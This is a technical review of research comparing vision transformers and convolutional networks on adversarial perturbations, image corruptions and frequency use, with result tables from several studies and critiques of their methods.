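If the perturbations that fool CNNs consist mostly of fine detail, smoothing an image before classifying it should help CNNs more than ViTs. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. They attacked the images with PGD at a radius of 4/255, then processed them in several ways. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. JPEG compression discards much of the fine detail in each small block. Non-local means averages similar patches, even if they are some distance apart, which removes noise and preserves contours.

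The table gives the share of attacked images that each network still got wrong:

| Network | No processing | Median filter | JPEG | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.5% | 97.2% | 90.2% | 35.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 33.2% |
| ViT-Res-16 (hybrid) | 100% | 96.7% | 57.5% | 12.3% |
| T2T-ViT-14 (hybrid) | 99.9% | 58.1% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 61.4% | 27.9% | 26.9% |
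| VGG-16 | 99.6% | 94.1% | 73.8% | 55.0% |

JPEG compression restored the correct label for most images with ResNet-50 but for only about one in ten with ViT-B/16. One simple explanation is that compression removes fine perturbations but leaves lower-frequency ones, along with the coarse structure that the CNN needs to classify the image correctly. Blur cannot account for the ViTs' higher error, because ViTs generally tolerate blur better than CNNs. ResNet-50 and T2T-ViT-14 responded similarly, which fits T2T-ViT-14's weakness under high-frequency perturbations.

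VGG-16 is a CNN but gained little from the median filter, so the results don't divide simply between CNNs and ViTs. Non-local means also complicates the explanation because it reduced the error of ViT-B/16 to 35.9%. This suggests that a denoiser can remove most of what fools a ViT if it does more than discard the finest detail.

Aldahdooh and colleagues' published spectra seem to contradict their defence results. In their examples, perturbations for ResNet-50 concentrate at low DCT frequencies, while those for ViTs usually spread over the whole spectrum. They infer that a wide spread makes a network more robust, because an attack has to alter more frequencies. Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with high-frequency distortion for ResNet-50 and low-frequency distortion for transformers. If ResNet perturbations were mostly low-frequency, JPEG compression should have left most of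 them in place. The published spectra show individual images, and under one attack the ResNets had a wider spread than two of the ViTs, so the measurements on 1,000 defended images deserve more weight.

The CNNs' advantage shrinks when the attacker expects the defence. Aldahdooh and colleagues repeated the test with an attack that optimises the perturbation over all the processing methods at once, so that it still works after any of them. With JPEG compression, the error of ResNet-50 rose from 27.9% to 85.4% and that of ViT-B/16 from 90.2% to 94.8%. With the median filter, ResNet-50's error rose from 61.4% to 95.7%. CNNs are therefore also vulnerable to perturbations that still work after fine detail is removed, although ordinary attacks don't usually produce them.

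## Noise, blur and other common corruptions

Sensor noise, poor focus and fog can also degrade photographs without anyone trying to fool a model. Researchers usually simulate these effects with the ImageNet-C benchmark (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applies 15 main types of corruption and four extra ones to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. If ViTs depend less on fine detail than CNNs do, they should do better on some corruptions and worse on others, a pattern that an average score would hide.

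### What each corruption does to the spectrum

Noise and blur both mainly affect high frequencies. Pixel noise adds random variation that obscures fine detail, whereas blur weakens the detail itself. Blur therefore tests how much a model relies on fine detail, and noise tests how sensitive it is to high-frequency disturbances.

Reducing contrast moves every pixel towards the image's average. At half contrast, the row 10, 12, 10, 12 becomes 10.5, 11.5, 10.5, 11.5. Every wave except the DC component shrinks by the same factor, so the balance between coarse and fine detail stays the same. Most of the change is still at low frequencies, because photographs have their strongest waves there. Fog adds a smooth, bright, cloud-like pattern and also lowers the contrast of the scene behind it.

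JPEG compression rounds the DCT coefficients of each 8-by-8 block, usually in larger steps at higher frequencies, so mild compression removes only weak fine detail. Strong compression also distorts coarse structure and leaves visible edges between blocks. These edges repeat every 8 pixels, which adds energy at multiples of 28 cycles per image in a 224-pixel image.

Yin and colleagues measured how much of each corruption is high-frequency. With X as the original image, C(X) as the corrupted one and H as a high-pass filter, they calculated

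high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

and averaged it over all test images and severities of CIFAR-10-C. Their filter keeps waves with at least 3 cycles per image both across and down, a much lower cutoff than in most studies of fine detail. By this measure, pure pixel noise has a share of about 71%.

The table shows what to expect from a network that depends less on fine detail than another does:

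| Corruption | Effect on the spectrum | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Adds power at all frequencies and swamps fine detail first | Gain, if the network is also less sensitive to disturbances in fine detail |
| Blur | Weakens fine detail | Gain |
| Fog | Adds a coarse pattern and lowers contrast | Loss |
| Lower contrast | Weakens all waves by the same factor | Loss or no difference |
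| Mild JPEG compression | Removes weak fine detail | Gain |
| Strong JPEG compression | Also distorts coarse structure and adds block edges | Smaller gain, or loss |

The loss is expected under fog because fog disturbs coarse structure, leaving fine detail as a fallback only for networks that use it. The prediction for contrast is weaker because low contrast affects every frequency band.

### The trade-off between noise and fog

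Yin and colleagues tested these expectations on CNNs before ViTs existed. On CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) in several ways. Noise training added random pixel noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 to the training images. Adversarial training used adversarial perturbations. A third network had a low-pass filter in front of it that kept frequencies up to 7 cycles per image along each axis. A fourth used AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, from which the researchers removed the brightness and contrast changes because these also appear in the benchmark. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severities:

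| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.4% |
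| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |

Noise training raised accuracy on shot noise by almost 25 points but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. Adversarial training and the low-pass filter produced the same kind of trade-off. Consistent with these scores, the networks' Fourier heat maps show that noise training and adversarial training made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. When the researchers added equally strong noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

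The trade-off also appeared on ImageNet. Noise training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast. A very mild high-pass filter had the opposite effect. It removed only the average brightness and exactly horizontal or vertical stripes, yet accuracy rose to 64.6% on fog and 49.1% on contrast, and fell to 39.8% on Gaussian noise.

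Average scores hide large differences between corruptions. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0%, but the mean corruption error (mCE) got worse, rising from 100 to 108. The mCE divides a network's error on each corruption by that of a reference network, here the ordinarily trained one, and averages the ratios. The error on fog nearly tripled, from 10.0% to 27.4%, which raised the mCE more than halving the error on shot noise lowered it.

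The results also show that the best method for noise is not the best for blur. Noise training improved accuracy on shot noise the most but lowered it on motion blur. The low-pass filter worked best on both kinds of blur in the table but helped much less with noise. It lets low-frequency noise through, and the network was not trained to handle that noise. The filter also did not always help with compression. On ImageNet, a filter that kept frequencies up to 22 cycles per image lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on JPEG images, compared with 5.4 points on unaltered images.

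The average spectrum of a corruption is an incomplete description of it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the fog corruption itself fell from 94.0% to 81.2% at the middle severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse structure, because photographs hold much of their energy at low frequencies. Another possible reason is that the fog corruption always brightens the picture and lowers its contrast, while random noise does neither.

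AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C except pixelation. A network can therefore become more robust to noise and fog at the same time, and the trade-off between the two is a side effect of particular training methods.

### Noise in one frequency band at a time

Park and Kim applied the same reasoning to ViTs. They disturbed each image x₀ with noise from a single band:

x_noise = x₀ + F⁻¹(F(δ) ⊙ M_f)

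Here δ is random noise, F is the Fourier transform, and the mask M_f keeps a window of frequencies around f. The window covers a tenth of the range from zero to the highest frequency, or about 11 cycles per image in a 224-pixel picture. High-frequency noise hurt the ResNet but had little effect on the ViT, which was vulnerable to low-frequency noise instead.

Both networks receive the same noise, so the test compares them fairly at each frequency. It is less reliable for comparing frequencies within one network. If the window is a ring, it contains more waves at higher frequencies, and the printed formula does not equalize the total noise energy across frequencies. Part of the ResNet's drop at high frequencies may therefore come from stronger noise. This would also make the ViT's weakness at low frequencies more striking, because the noise is weakest there.

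Park and Kim also conclude that attention favours shape and convolution favours texture, but frequency is a poor guide to either.

### ViTs and CNNs on each type of corruption

If the ViT in this test is typical, ViTs should have their largest advantage under pixel noise and do worst under fog and contrast changes. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) provides the scores needed to check this, comparing ViTs with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets. Both kinds of network were trained first on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet.

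The closest match in size is between ViT-L/16, with 305 million parameters, and BiT-m r101x3, with 388 million. ViT-B/16 has 87 million. The table gives accuracy at the highest severity:

| Corruption | BiT-m r101x3 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/16 minus BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 36.3% | 23.3% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Defocus blur | 33.8% | 31.7% | 36.7% | +2.9 |
| Motion blur | 38.5% | 43.4% | 49.7% | +11.2 |
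| Glass blur | 16.3% | 28.8% | 36.3% | +20.1 |
| Fog | 26.6% | 42.1% | 48.0% | +21.4 |
| Contrast | 17.3% | 12.9% | 18.9% | +1.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 27.5% | 41.9% | 49.9% | +22.4 |
| Pixelation | 56.9% | 60.8% | 70.1% | +13.2 |
| JPEG compression | 56.1% | 57.5% | 63.5% | +7.4 |

The frequency account's prediction fails for fog, where the large ViT was more than 21 points ahead. It also fails for noise at this severity, since ViT-B/16 scored lower on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise than every BiT network, including one with fewer than a third as many parameters. Paul and Chen write that ViTs did consistently better on everything except contrast, but their own scores for ViT-B/16 contradict this. The ViTs did do poorly on contrast, as the frequency account predicts, but on no other low-frequency corruption.

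Averaged over all five severities, ViT-L/16's advantage grows to between 9 and 11 points under the three kinds of noise. It is still larger under fog, at 12 points, but only 2 points under the contrast corruption. The ViT resists moderate noise better, but a simple preference for coarse structure would not produce this pattern across corruptions.

Some of these gaps also exist without any corruption. BiT and ViT-L/16 have nearly equal published ImageNet accuracies, 84.7% and 85.2%. But when Paul and Chen tested them on 1,000 unaltered images for another experiment, BiT scored 79% and the ViT 83%. If the same gap applies to the corruption tests, ViT-L/16 had no real advantage at the highest severity of Gaussian noise, defocus blur or contrast.

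The ViT's largest gains were on elastic distortion and glass blur, which a power spectrum describes badly. Elastic distortion stretches small regions of the image, and glass blur swaps nearby pixels. Both move content, which changes the phases of the image's frequency components as well as their magnitudes, and a power spectrum omits phase. A ViT may tolerate these shifts for reasons unrelated to how much fine detail it uses.

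Paul and Chen also made Fourier heat maps from 1,000 images. They summarise each map by percentiles, so a 90th percentile of 13.1% means that nine tenths of the tested waves caused an error rate of 13.1% or less:

| Percentile of the heat map | ResNet-50 | BiT-m r101x3 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 21.8% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| 50th | 40.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| 90th | 58.9% | 23.0% | 13.1% |

The ResNet-50 made many more errors at high frequencies, whereas BiT and the ViT stayed accurate over most of the map. At the 50th percentile, ResNet-50's error rate was 33 points higher than the ViT's, and BiT, which has no attention, closed 24 of those points. Paul and Chen suggest that BiT's larger pretraining dataset and greater width could explain this. The remaining gap between BiT and the ViT is 7 to 10 points at all three percentiles, so it looks more like a general difference in error than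 a special resistance to certain frequencies. The ViT's error rates in the heat maps are lower than its ordinary error of about 15% on unaltered images, so the maps must use a more lenient measure of error or an easier set of images.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested similar networks with three amounts of pretraining. The largest set, JFT-300M, contains about 300 million images. Their accuracies are averages over all 19 types of corruption and all severities:

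| Network | Parameters | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21K first | JFT-300M first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 53.4% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 54.5% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 52.2% | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 49.3% | 70.0% | 76.1% |

ViT-L/16 went from 4 points behind ResNet-101x3 to about 7 points ahead when both were pretrained on more data. The ViT used attention in both cases, so attention's smoothing of tokens cannot by itself explain the model's robustness to corruption. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did not analyse their results by frequency.

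The best corruption score that Paul and Chen list belongs to a CNN. An EfficientNet trained with Noisy Student, a method that uses extra unlabelled images and strong augmentation, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 28.3, compared with 45.5 for ViT-L/16 and 76.7 for ResNet-50. Scores are relative to AlexNet, and lower is better.

### When noise and blur pull apart

*Frequency Regularization* (Lu, 2025) describes a network biased towards coarse structure that resisted the loss of fine detail but not noise, although frequency accounts usually predict that such a network will resist both noise and blur. Lu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, a standard method that penalises large weights. Accuracy on unaltered images was 94.5% with weight decay and 92.0% without it. On low-resolution images, which lack fine detail as blurred ones do, weight decay improved accuracy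 by more than 6%. Under Gaussian noise, however, accuracy fell faster with weight decay than without it.

Lu attributes both effects to a preference for low frequencies. He measured the high-frequency energy of the first layer's filters before and after training:

SSR = (E_before − E_after) / E_before

The energy grew to about 5.5 times its starting value without weight decay (a score of −4.46) and about 2.4 times with it (−1.40). But weight decay shrinks weights at every frequency, and the score doesn't compare high-frequency with low-frequency energy, so it isn't evidence that the filters came to favour coarse patterns. The score also doesn't cover later layers.

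The result on low-resolution images is better evidence that the network relied less on fine detail, although its higher accuracy on unaltered images accounts for part of the gain. Lu argues that noise then hurt the network by disrupting the low frequencies it depended on. This conflicts with Yin and colleagues' finding that networks biased towards low frequencies withstood noise better. A simpler reading is that weight decay made the network rely less on fine detail without making it less sensitive to disturbances in that detail. Lu studied one small CNN on one dataset, so the finding may not extend to other networks.

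ViTs can also improve on noise and blur separately. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a pretrained ViT on 10,000 ImageNet images with different levels of either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on either corruption improved accuracy on new images with that corruption but made almost no difference on images with the other. If both corruptions tested a single dependence on fine detail, training on one should have helped with the other.

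### Corruption scores of recent networks

Comparisons between ViTs give the frequency account some support. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) ranked 1,174 pretrained networks by ImageNet accuracy with and without Gaussian noise. ViTs with 32-pixel patches held their rank better under noise than those with 16-pixel patches, and a lower input resolution also helped. Large patches can reduce accuracy on other corruptions. In Paul and Chen's scores, ViT-L/32 was 5.5 points below ViT-L/16 on Gaussian noise but about 10 points below it on fog and contrast. This fits the trade-off, since larger patches appear to preserve less fine detail.

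*Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small ViTs on noise with different spectra, while merging some of their tokens to save computation. The models, DeiT-S and ViT-S, have the same basic design but were trained differently. On blue noise, which is strongest at high frequencies, ViT-S scored 53.1% and DeiT-S 50.4%. On plasma noise, a cloud-like pattern that is strongest at low frequencies, ViT-S scored 33.5% and DeiT-S 51.7%. The ranking of two ViTs can therefore reverse between high-frequency and low-frequency noise.

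Contrast is no longer a consistent weakness of ViTs relative to CNNs. *Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) compares eight methods of classifying corrupted CIFAR-10 images with three pretrained networks. When the contrast corruption increased from severity 2 to 3, ResNet-50 lost 7.5 to 11.6 points, depending on the method, while DINOv3, a ViT, lost at most 4.1 and a CLIP ViT at most 6.2. The networks were trained very differently, so attention may not be the reason. The result also depends on which ViT is tested. In *NEO* (2025), ViT-Small classified 16.0% of the low-contrast images in ImageNet-C correctly, and ViT-Large classified 39.7%.

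*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image representations, found that, of the 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C, only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across the networks it tested. CLIP's accuracy began to drop noticeably at severity 3 for Gaussian noise and severity 4 for shot noise.

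## Whether architecture, training or data causes the difference

Early studies often compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet, with a ViT-B/16 with 86 million parameters and extra pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Besides attention, these networks differ in size, training images, training recipe and how the first layer divides the image. Some ViTs also have a different training objective, such as matching images with captions instead of predicting labels. Any of these differences could change which frequencies a network uses.

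The usual set-ups differ even when the networks are about the same size. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, start from these two:

| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 22 million |
| Optimiser | SGD, with one learning rate for all weights | AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight |
| Learning rate | Drops tenfold three times | Falls smoothly |
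| Strong augmentation | None | RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU, a smooth version of ReLU |
| First layer | Overlapping 7-by-7 filters | Separate 16-by-16 patches |

A controlled test changes one factor and holds the others fixed. It should also compare networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images and prepare the test images identically. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) reports that preparing the images differently raised one BiT network's accuracy from 74.0% to 80.1% on ImageNet and from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

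The training recipe is the hardest factor to hold fixed, because a recipe that suits one architecture can ruin the training of another. Researchers can train both networks with the same recipe, which may put one at a disadvantage, or train each with its own best recipe, in which case their training differs again.

### DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with matched training

Bai, Mei and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet, and the two reached 76.8% and 76.9% accuracy. Under AutoAttack with a radius of 0.001, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50, a gap of 4.3 points. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* had reported a 35-point gap between ViT-S/16 and a ResNet-50 (32x4d) under the same attack. Most of that gap is absent between networks that match in size, training images and accuracy.

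The researchers next trained both networks on adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255. DeiT-S at first learned almost nothing, because strong augmentation and adversarial perturbations together made the images too hard. Raising the strength of the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes solved this. The table shows the results against perturbations of the same size:

| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
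|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

Replacing the ReLU activation function closed the whole gap. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and Bai, Mei and colleagues cite earlier work in which this lack of smoothness weakened adversarial training.

The two networks did not share a training recipe in this experiment, although the paper describes the result as a CNN adopting the transformer's recipe. ResNet-50 kept its own optimiser and had no strong augmentation, because its training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with the augmentation. Changing its activation function closed the gap, and that is a small change to the architecture, unrelated to attention. The training recipe also mattered. When DeiT-S was trained with the CNN's recipe, its accuracy under PGD fell to 31.9%,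 almost the same as that of the ResNet-50 with ReLU.

Data augmentation also removed DeiT-S's apparent advantage over ResNet-50 against an attack that covers up to a tenth of the picture with misleading texture patches. Without adversarial training, accuracy under this attack was 47.7% for DeiT-S and 19.7% for ResNet-50. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment raised it to 52.4%.

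The gap on corrupted and unusual images was harder to close. The next table includes ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, whose pictures have been repainted to remove their original textures. ImageNet-C scores are mean corruption errors (mCE), so lower is better:

| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
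| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best mixture | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

The best training recipe combined SGD, a smoothly falling learning rate, RandAugment and Mixup. Bai, Mei and colleagues conclude that the training recipe isn't the main cause of the gap, yet this one removed 5.6 of the 9.9 points on ImageNet-C, 2.5 of the 4.7 on Stylized-ImageNet, and only about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A. They chose it by its scores on the same benchmarks, which may slightly inflate the ResNet's results.

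They credit the rest to the transformer's architecture, partly because knowledge distillation did not transfer this advantage. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S still had an mCE of 54.2, compared with 49.3 for a DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50. Their hybrid, which feeds ResNet-18 features into a small DeiT, also beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet. Other hybrids, however, had done about as badly as CNNs under high-frequency adversarial perturbations. Transformer blocks also add feed-forward layers, GELU and layer normalisation along with attention, so the hybrid's gain can't be credited to attention alone.

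The size of the remaining gap also depends on how the researchers match the networks. After 300 passes through the training data, DeiT-S and ResNet-101, which has about twice as many parameters, had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, at 79.9% and 80.2%. DeiT-S led by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, 3.0 on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet.

### CNN designs changed one element at a time

If attention causes the remaining gap, a CNN should not be able to close it. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* by giving CNNs parts of the transformer's design other than attention. In their main experiments, they trained every network with the same 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept computation close to that of DeiT-S.

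They began with four versions of a ResNet that use depth-wise convolution, in which each filter processes a single channel. These were about as accurate as DeiT-S on ordinary images but less robust to corruption. The researchers then made three changes:

- They replaced the first layers with separate patches of 4, 8 or 16 pixels a side.
- They enlarged the depth-wise filters from 3 by 3 to as much as 13 by 13.
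- They kept only one of the three activation layers and one of the three normalisation layers in each block.

The table shows the effect on two of the four networks. In ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW, the depth-wise convolution comes first in each block, as in ConvNeXt:

| Change | ResNet-DW, ImageNet | ResNet-DW, mCE | ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW, ImageNet | ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 50.1 | 79.7% | 47.9 |
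| 16-pixel patches | 78.5% | 44.3 | 77.9% | 43.9 |
| Fewer activation and normalisation layers | 79.4% | 49.3 | 80.5% | 45.0 |
| 16-pixel patches and 11-by-11 filters | 79.0% | 42.5 | 78.0% | 43.7 |
| All three | 79.4% | 42.3 | 79.2% | 40.9 |

DeiT-S scored 79.8% on ImageNet and had an mCE of 42.8. With all three changes, all four CNNs had a lower mCE than DeiT-S and also beat it on Stylized-ImageNet and on two collections of drawings and other renditions. Models of this size therefore don't need self-attention to match DeiT-S's robustness to corruption.

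Patches produced the largest single gain in both networks. Larger patches may lose fine detail here for the same reason as in the CLIP ViTs, although Wang, Bai and colleagues didn't test this. If the first layer outputs 96 channels, the width of these networks' first stage, it can keep all 48 colour values of a 4-pixel patch but must compress the 192 values of an 8-pixel patch, or the 768 of a 16-pixel patch, into 96 numbers. Robustness rose with patch size across the four networks. Patches of 4 pixels made the mCE slightly worse in three of them, while patches of 8 pixels improved it by 1.6 to 2.8 points and patches of 16 pixels by 4.0 to 5.8 points. The 16-pixel patches also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points.

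Shrinking the grid early seems to account for most of the gain on repainted images, whereas robustness to corruption depends more on the patches themselves. When a stack of four small convolutions shrank the image to the same 14-by-14 grid, ResNet-DW had an mCE of 48.4, compared with 44.3 for the patches. On the repainted images of Stylized-ImageNet, it scored 16.2% with the convolutions and 17.0% with the patches.

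The comparison favours the CNNs in one respect, because Wang, Bai and colleagues tried several arrangements of their activation and normalisation layers before choosing which to keep, while DeiT-S had no comparable search. The worst arrangement raised the mCE to 65.1. Attention may still contribute to DeiT-S's robustness, since two designs can reach the same robustness in different ways.

### ConvNeXt against ViT and Swin

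Pinto and colleagues instead compared public networks, each trained with its designers' own recipe. They object, correctly, that the 100-pass schedule in Bai, Mei and colleagues' main tests makes DeiT perform below its best, but DeiT-S was also ahead after 300 passes.

All the networks in the next table were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as cartoons and toys, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings:

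| Network | Type | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R101x3 | CNN | 387 million | 78.2% | 27.1% | 47.0% | 34.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 86 million | 78.0% | 24.2% | 43.2% | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CNN | 88 million | 85.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% | 48.6% |
| Swin-B | ViT | 87 million | 84.7% | 49.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ViT | 304 million | 84.4% | 47.1% | 61.5% | 46.0% |
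| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 196 million | 86.3% | 58.2% | 64.6% | 50.1% |
| Swin-L | ViT | 195 million | 85.8% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 48.9% |

ConvNeXt-B did better than Swin-B on every test, while ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were close. The older BiT also beat ViT-B/16 at almost the same ImageNet accuracy, although BiT is more than four times as large. Pinto and colleagues found no overall winner when they added tests of whether networks' confidence matched their accuracy and how well they detected unfamiliar images. On cue-conflict images, ViT-L/16 classified by shape far more often than any other network (47.2%), but ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B were almost equal, at 30.8% and 30.6%.

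The three studies agree that CNNs can be as robust as transformers to at least some changes, but they disagree about why and when. Bai, Mei and colleagues credit attention for transformers' advantage on corrupted and unusual images, whereas Wang, Bai and colleagues closed that gap without attention. Bai, Mei and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet, so they could not separate attention from the other features of a transformer, which makes the study by Wang, Bai and colleagues stronger evidence about the cause.

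Studies also disagree about patch size. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that larger patches worked better and that 4-pixel patches hardly helped. But in Pinto and colleagues' tests, the most robust networks were ConvNeXt and Swin, which both start from 4-pixel patches, and ViTs with 32-pixel patches did consistently worse than those with 16-pixel patches. Large patches may help a ResNet trained only on ImageNet but be unnecessary in a network with more pretraining and a different design. The benchmarks also differed, since Pinto and colleagues did not test the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

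### Equal robustness with different frequencies

None of these three studies filtered images by frequency or added noise to one band at a time, so equal scores don't prove that two networks use the same frequencies. Suppose one network errs on 30% of noisy images and 50% of blurred ones, while another errs on 50% of noisy images and 30% of blurred ones. Both have an average error of 40%, but the first depends more on fine detail and the second is more sensitive to disturbances in it.

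Two earlier experiments tested frequency directly with closely matched training: the filtering test of ViT-B and ResNet-101, and Park and Kim's noise test. Both found a difference between the ViT and the CNN. A shared training recipe can therefore remove much of a robustness gap and still leave a difference in frequency use.

However, these experiments used ordinary ResNets. ConvNeXt-L later matched ViT-L/16 on low-pass images and beat it on high-pass ones, so at least part of the earlier difference doesn't hold for every CNN. The published scores don't show whether the robust CNNs that Wang, Bai and colleagues built use fine detail the way DeiT-S does.

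### Training methods within one architecture

Comparing networks with the same architecture isolates the effect of training. Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 ResNet-50s differ only in how they were trained, and none used extra data. Training on very small adversarial perturbations raised one network's accuracy under a weak PGD attack from 18.9% to 46.9%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 75.6%. That 28-point gain is much larger than the 4-point gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, though the attacks differ.

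Training also changed which frequencies the networks used. Adversarially trained networks could recognise almost nothing from high frequencies alone. Newer training recipes mainly improved accuracy on high-pass images and left it about the same on low-pass images. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort and mix training images, performed best on low-pass images. It also recognised some high-pass images that most of the other networks could not.

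Gavrikov and Keuper wanted to know whether such differences predict how well a network handles new images. They took the shares of ordinary accuracy that a network keeps on low-pass and high-pass images, which they call its low- and high-frequency bias, and correlated them with four kinds of performance:

| Performance on | Low-frequency bias | High-frequency bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | No meaningful correlation | Positive |
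| Corrupted and naturally hard images | No meaningful correlation | Positive |
| Drawings, renditions and repainted images | No meaningful correlation | Positive |
| Adversarial images | Positive | Negative |

Across all 48 networks, those that kept more accuracy without fine detail did not handle corruption better, as would be expected if dependence on fine detail made CNNs fragile in general. This overall result combines opposite trends. When Gavrikov and Keuper left out the adversarially trained networks, low-frequency bias had a moderate positive correlation with every kind of performance except accuracy on ordinary images. Among the adversarially trained networks, more low-frequency bias went with lower accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted images.

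Performance rose sharply as networks began to recognise a few high-pass images, then levelled off or fell. The network with the strongest high-frequency bias classified only about 9% of those images correctly on average. Some ability to use fine detail may improve a network's performance, or training methods that improve accuracy may also improve this ability. A correlation across 48 networks can't distinguish between these explanations.

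### Contrastive and masked-image training in ViTs

ViTs with the same architecture can also differ in frequency use because of their training objective. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared two ViT-B/16 networks pretrained on ImageNet without labels. One was trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method that trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered views of one image and different outputs for different images. The other was trained with SimMIM, which trains a network to predict masked patches.

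Park and colleagues measured the strength of the highest frequency on the token grid relative to the lowest, as Park and Kim had done. The contrastive network had much weaker high frequencies than the masked-image network. In the contrastive network's later layers, attention spread over the whole object and was almost the same for every token. They found that such attention adds nearly the same vector to all tokens.

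Adding the same vector to every token can raise the mean and so lower the measure without removing detail. The spectra also describe the token grid, not the pixels, so they don't show that the contrastive network ignores fine detail in the image.

Adding noise to the input images gives better evidence. High-frequency noise reduced the masked-image network's accuracy much more than the contrastive network's. Park and colleagues found this using a linear classifier on fixed features, and got consistent results after training the whole network on labels. These results agree with the earlier filtering test, in which SimMIM pretraining improved a ViT's performance on high-pass images. The pretraining objective can therefore change both how sensitive a ViT is to high-frequency noise and how much fine detail it can use.

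The two objectives can also work together. Park and colleagues trained a ViT on the combined loss

L = (1 − λ) · L_masked + λ · L_contrastive

where λ sets the weight of the contrastive part. With λ at 0.2, the network strengthened high token frequencies in its early layers and weakened them in its later ones. Combined training produced higher ImageNet accuracy than either objective alone.

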